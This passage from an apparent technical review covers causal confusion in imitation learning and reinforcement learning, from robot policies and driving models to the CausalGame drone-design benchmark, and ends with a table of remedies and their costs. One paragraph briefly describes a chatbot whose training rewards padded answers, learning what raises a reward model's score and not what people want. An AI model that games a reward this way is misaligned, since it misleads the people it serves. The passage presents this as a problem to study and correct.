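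How a robot learns from its trials also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) let a pretrained robot policy practise many tasks and compared three ways of using the results. The first method imitated only the successful runs. The other two used both successes and failures to train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow each action. With the second method, the robot took whichever of several proposed actions the critic rated highest. The third changed the policy itself to produce actions that the critic rated highly.

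As the number of practice tasks grew, both methods that used a critic prevented forgetting and improved performance on tasks the robot had never practised. Imitating successful runs generalised much less. The critic may help because it estimates the effect of each action, whereas imitating a successful run also reinforces the actions in it that did nothing useful. Changing the policy worked better than choosing among proposals.

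Some of the benefit of a robot's own attempts may have little to do with learning what causes success. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) found that a robot trained further on expert demonstrations of picking things up completely lost its ability to put them down. Adding its own attempts at various tasks, many of them unsuccessful, improved its performance even on tasks outside the training data. Those attempts seem to have helped partly by keeping the robot from forgetting what it could already do.

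Reinforcement learning corrects a false link only if the policy's own behaviour disturbs it. Driving disturbs the link between the brake light and pedestrians, but reaching for a cup doesn't move the bowl beside it. A robot that finds the cup by aiming to the right of the bowl will therefore keep earning full reward as long as the bowl stays in place. DeepMind's agent that followed an expert to the coloured spheres had the same problem. Someone has to vary the surroundings too, which fits Korniak and colleagues' finding that variety among the practice tasks was critical.

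### When trials and experts fall short

Developers can't safely let a policy learn from crashes in real traffic. De Haan and colleagues point out that developers also can't put a human driver into a dangerous situation to see how the driver would respond. Trials with real robots also take up equipment and staff. Simulators avoid these problems but have errors of their own. The driving world models Vista and GEM rarely generate crashes, so a policy that practised inside them could receive no penalty for most of its collisions.

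Experts may also give poor advice about situations they would never get into. A driver shown a single frame from a skidding car has to choose a steering angle without feeling how the car moves. Letting an operator take over while the car is moving makes this easier, but it provides corrections only when the operator notices a problem in time.

Even perfect advice can mislead a learner that lacks the expert's knowledge. In the Super Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, while the learner saw only features of the screen. In the two-box example described earlier, suppose the prize is worth 1 and anyone may look inside a box first for a fee of 0.1. The expert always advises opening the right box and earns 1. A learner trained with DAgger can't tell which box the expert will recommend, so it chooses at random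 and earns 0.5 on average. The expert never advises looking first, because it never needs to. A learner trained with reinforcement learning can discover by trial and error that looking first earns 0.9.

That requires a correct reward, because the policy will learn any mistakes in it, and designers often have to build the reward by hand. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) adds reinforcement learning to an imitation-trained driving model and uses a reward with five terms. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes another driving system, RAD, which relies on specialised rewards to teach the policy cause and effect.

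When the reward is a model trained on people's choices, more trials can make matters worse, because they teach the chatbot what raises the score, not what people want. Developers can apply the idea behind DAgger by asking people to judge the chatbot's new answers. In the earlier padding example, if people compared a hundred padded answers with equally good short ones, the padded answers would win about 50 times, give or take 5, which is enough to show that the reward model's prediction of 70 is wrong. But new judgements help only if people can see what matters. The people who approved of the robot hand hovering in front of the object would approve again unless they had a second camera angle.

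## What more data and larger models fix

Corrections, trials and second camera angles take effort on every new task. A developer might hope that scale will remove causal mistakes instead, since language models have improved for years largely through more data and larger networks. Whether it does depends on whether the developer increases the number of records, their variety or the ability of the learner.

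### More records of the same kind

More records of the same kind reduce random error. In the robot-arm example, raising the number of attempts from 2,000 to 200,000 would cut the standard error of the estimate based on reminders from about 5 percentage points to about 0.5. The simple comparison of slow and fast attempts would also become ten times as precise, but its estimate would approach −14 points instead of the true +10. More data doesn't improve the clone trained on lucky gambles either.

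Collecting more data also doesn't fix a flaw that every recording shares. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play 3D video games from more than 8,300 hours of human play. Compression had slightly altered every recorded frame, but the model saw uncompressed frames when it played. It did well on the recordings but badly in the games. The researchers narrowed the gap by randomly varying the colour, blur and noise of the training images, and by resizing images in exactly the same way for training and play.

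More data and larger models fix some causal confusion. In the earlier driving example, training favoured copying because it was wrong in 5% of steps, compared with 6% for a policy that used the view of the road. With more examples and a larger network, the second policy might be wrong in only 3% of steps, and training would then favour it. The images already contained the cause of the driver's actions, but the smaller network couldn't extract it reliably.

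Yue and colleagues' game-playing model receives the player's previous actions as an input, which can lead it to copy them. This copying was pronounced when they had little training data. In a toy problem where they could measure exactly how much a policy relied on true causes, more data and deeper networks increased that reliance. In game models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, an approximate measure of it also improved with size and training time. Adding a separate network to produce the detailed actions also reduced copying. The benefit in actual play was modest. Over 16 attempts each, the largest model averaged 36.8 seconds on a hovercraft circuit and the smallest averaged 41.1, but the smallest model's times varied by about 9 seconds.

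A larger network still can't find tail lights in drone footage that records only positions and speeds.

### Variety that breaks a false link

New records can break a false link if they contain combinations that the old ones lacked, but a larger dataset doesn't necessarily contain them. Open X-Embodiment is a public dataset of over a million robot recordings, assembled from many smaller collections. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this dataset to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. Both tasks are in the dataset, but in different collections. The scenery and camera angles vary little within a collection, so a policy can often choose its actions from the background without using the instruction.

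Xing and colleagues measure such a link by how much the viewpoint reveals about the task, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). For two equally large collections that share no tasks or viewpoints, and in which the two vary independently:

link = 4 / (4 + D)

D is the sum, in bits, of the task variety and viewpoint variety within each of the two collections. If each collection has one task and one viewpoint, D is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each of the four quantities is 2 bits, so D is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. But the viewpoint still identifies the collection a recording comes from, which narrows the possible tasks from eight to four. If both collections used the same four viewpoints equally often, the viewpoint would not help identify the collection.

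The researchers tested this on a real robot arm with π0, a policy that had already learned from large robot datasets. They trained it further on one object filmed only from viewpoint A and another filmed only from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, it succeeded 20% of the time and often went for the wrong object. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success with the swapped viewpoints to 75%, and the policy stopped going for the wrong object. Using software to generate the missing views of the original two objects, instead of adding a third object, raised success to 55%.

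Even with the third object, the recordings still fit more than one rule. A policy could obey the instruction every time, or it could obey the instruction only for the third object and go by the viewpoint for the other two. The extra demonstrations probably worked because obeying the instruction every time had become the simpler rule, and neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Filming the first two objects from both viewpoints would give the policy direct evidence of which rule is right.

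Adding variety carelessly can make a model generalize worse. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because the viewpoint alone was now enough to identify the task.

Adding variety in one respect also does not add it in others. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate play from 40,000 hours of public video covering more than 1,000 games. The scenery and rules in such a dataset vary enormously. But players choose which videos to publish, so embarrassing defeats may be as rare in a dataset this large as in a small one.

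### Choosing demonstrations by their effect

A developer who can't collect new demonstrations can look for those that do harm. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it 25 to 100 times, and score each run +1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For every action in those runs, estimate how much each demonstration encouraged the policy to take it.
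4. Multiply these estimates by the scores of the runs, average them for each demonstration, and drop the demonstrations that come out lowest.

The third step uses influence functions, which approximate how a trained model would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. This way, developers don't have to retrain the policy once for each demonstration they leave out. Filtering out failures would not help here, because every demonstration had succeeded.

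In one test, a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background. The trained policy often pulled horizontally whenever the background was white, even with a book on top, and succeeded in 44% of trials. After CUPID rebalanced the demonstrations, the retrained policy succeeded in 84%. A rival method, which learned to recognise situations typical of failed runs, misidentified the book on top, rather than the background, as the cause of failure.

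In another test, the demonstrator slid a bin under a shelf in two-thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up first in the rest. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. The policies trained on the data CUPID selected succeeded 84–88% of the time.

CUPID could succeed because the demonstrations included some vertical pulls against white backgrounds and some bins picked up first. It can't supply behaviour that is missing from the data. It also needs test runs under the conditions that matter, and its estimates don't account for how demonstrations interact. On one benchmark task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. The tests used 120 to 300 demonstrations per task, and scoring them all takes about as much computation as training the policy.

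This selection still helped after large-scale pretraining. When Agia and colleagues trained π0 further on two of the tasks, it too did much better with the selected demonstrations.

### Whether capable models correct for selection

Language models are trained on many explanations of survivorship bias, so a capable one might account for it unprompted. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on drone design. Each model divided armour among components such as the engine, wings and antenna. It received records of past flights, but only for drones that survived. It could then fly up to 200 test drones in at most ten batches before submitting a final design, which the researchers tested on 1,000 simulated drones.

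In one scenario, a working antenna gives the drone away:

working antenna → detection by the enemy → loss of the drone

The best design leaves the antenna unprotected, and about 82% of drones with this design survive. Storms break some antennas, and drones with broken antennas are more likely to escape notice, so most survivors have damaged antennas. This pattern could lead a designer to add armour there by mistake. In another scenario, low-flying drones are lost more often because of electromagnetic interference in the areas where they fly low, rather than because of their altitude. The best design for that scenario has a survival rate of about 80%.

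The models worked in two modes. In one they took many turns, using tools and reading the results, and in the other they wrote a single program. Averaged over all the models and these two scenarios, the survival rates were:

| Past flights shown | Many turns | Single program |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| None | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| Balanced sample | 72.5% | 72.6% |

Replacing the survivors' records with a balanced sample raised survival by 8.7 percentage points in the first mode and 7.2 in the second, so the models were evidently not correcting well for the selection. In the first mode, they did 4 points better with no records than with survivors' records, but that difference is only suggestive because repeated runs by the same model often differed by around 10 points.

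Selection explains about half of the shortfall in the first mode, since the best designs average 81%. The small number of test drones may explain part of the rest. If a model flies 20 drones of a design with a true survival rate of 70%, the measured rate will typically fall between 60% and 80% by chance. Ten such batches aren't enough to rank ten designs reliably, so a model has to work out the mechanism from the damage and the weather. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival with light antenna armour, then submitted a design with twice as much.

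Understanding the mechanism seemed to protect models from being misled by lucky batches. Among runs whose test designs had survived 75–85% of the time, survival in the final test fell by an average of 4.5 points when the model's report had not explained the mechanism and rose by 3 points when it had. Such explanations were rare, and the other language models that graded the reports gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions.

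More computation for reasoning did not consistently help. Across all 14 scenarios, GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its ordinary setting, 67.8% at a higher one and 65.4% at the highest. Running the models in a coding-agent framework helped more, raising survival by an average of 6.9 points across the five tested. Stronger models have come out since this test in July 2026, so its scores don't show the limit of what language models can do.

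### Learning to experiment by imitation

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained to imitate experts can learn how to find causes, even if its training data doesn't contain the causes it will later need to find.

Their simplest task has five variables, A to E, connected by a new random causal graph in each episode. The expert first sets each variable in turn and observes how the others change. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chooses the best intervention. A network is trained on a practically unlimited supply of these episodes to predict the expert's actions.

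During training, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E. The clone ran the experiments itself, found the new link and used it, earning close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than simple rules did, such as repeating the setting that had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables and a cue showing which five mattered, it also experimented correctly on sets of variables it had never seen together.

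This doesn't contradict the limits on learning from records. The clone couldn't have learned from its training data that D influences E, and it had to intervene to find out. It had learned a procedure for finding out. It could learn that procedure by imitation because the expert has no private knowledge. The expert experiments in a set order, then acts on results that the clone can also see. An expert who already knew the graph would skip the experiments, and its clone would have to guess, as in the example of the two boxes.

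Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one game, an agent had to pick the object that was unique in colour, shape or texture, but in training the right object was unique in all three. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape when the three features no longer picked out the same object. Lampinen and colleagues also gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, four worked examples of experiments in which one of two features turned out to matter. It could then handle a case where a third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

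All these tasks had few variables and few possible experiments. The drone game is a harder test because it gave models few trials, noisy results and a misleading history. It is only an indirect test, though, because the models had not been trained on demonstrations of the game. They did moderately well when given no history, which suggests that they could experiment to some extent and that the biased records hindered them.

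It therefore matters which records a developer collects. Scientific papers and accounts of debugging describe people who begin without the answer, try something and report the result. A skilled operator who already knows how to handle an object leaves no such record. Asking operators to work with unfamiliar objects and record their unsuccessful tests would give a clone examples of experimentation to learn from.

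### What the remedies cost

The main remedies described so far differ in what they require and in how far researchers have tested them.

| Remedy | Mistake addressed | Extra data or access | Key assumption | Largest setting where it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging out luck (ESPER) | Selection on outcomes | All attempts, including failures | A good model of the environment | Five million frames of a puzzle game |
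| Reweighting and doubly robust estimation | Selection on outcomes | The chance that each record was kept | No unrecorded reason for keeping it | Chatbot training on comparisons |
| Training on facts the model knows | Writer's hidden knowledge | Five questions to the model per claim | Its replies show what it knows | About 2,000 examples, 4-billion-parameter model |
| Past states as instruments | Lasting hidden noise | None | The noise ends after a limited time | Simulated robots, up to 50 demonstrations |
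| Stressing or predicting changes in action | Copying the previous action | None | The previous action is the misleading clue | Simulated city driving |
| Ties | Misleading cue in preferences | Equally good pairs that differ in the cue | Developers know the cue | 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 ties |
| Reasons for choices | Misleading cue in preferences | A reason for at least some choices | The reasons are true | Four simulated robot tasks |
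| Expert corrections | Causal confusion, distribution shift | An expert who watches or labels trial runs | The learner can see what the expert uses | 8,300 hours of video games (effect not isolated) |
| Learning from the agent's own trials | Causal confusion | A safe place to try other actions | The expert's action is the best one | Eight sets of software tasks |
| Bridging demonstrations | Link between task and surroundings | New recordings that cross the two | Developers know what to vary | One robot arm, three objects |
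| Selection by influence | Misleading demonstrations | 25–100 test runs | Better examples are in the data | 300 demonstrations |
| Cloning experimenters | Unknown causes | Records of experiments, and freedom to experiment in use | Few variables, informative trials | Ten variables |

Logging a random sample of a model's failures is the easiest place to start, since it requires little more than storage. The remedies for copying need only a small additional network, so they should be practical at any scale. Tied pairs take little work to produce if software can generate them, but much more if a person has to check each one.

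Collecting expert corrections can also be practical. They made up less than 1% of Yue and colleagues' game dataset, or under about 83 hours. For language model agents, trying other actions in a copy of a website mainly takes computation. Trials with physical robots are harder. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a person often has to supervise attempts or reset the scene, and that a failure can damage objects. Reinforcement learning, which may need thousands of attempts, is therefore much more practical in software or a simulator.

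Selecting data by influence would roughly double the computation for a large training run. Agia and colleagues suggest selecting the data with a small policy and then training the large one on it, as they did with π0. This works if the same demonstrations harm both policies, but a large policy may learn a shortcut that the small one did not.
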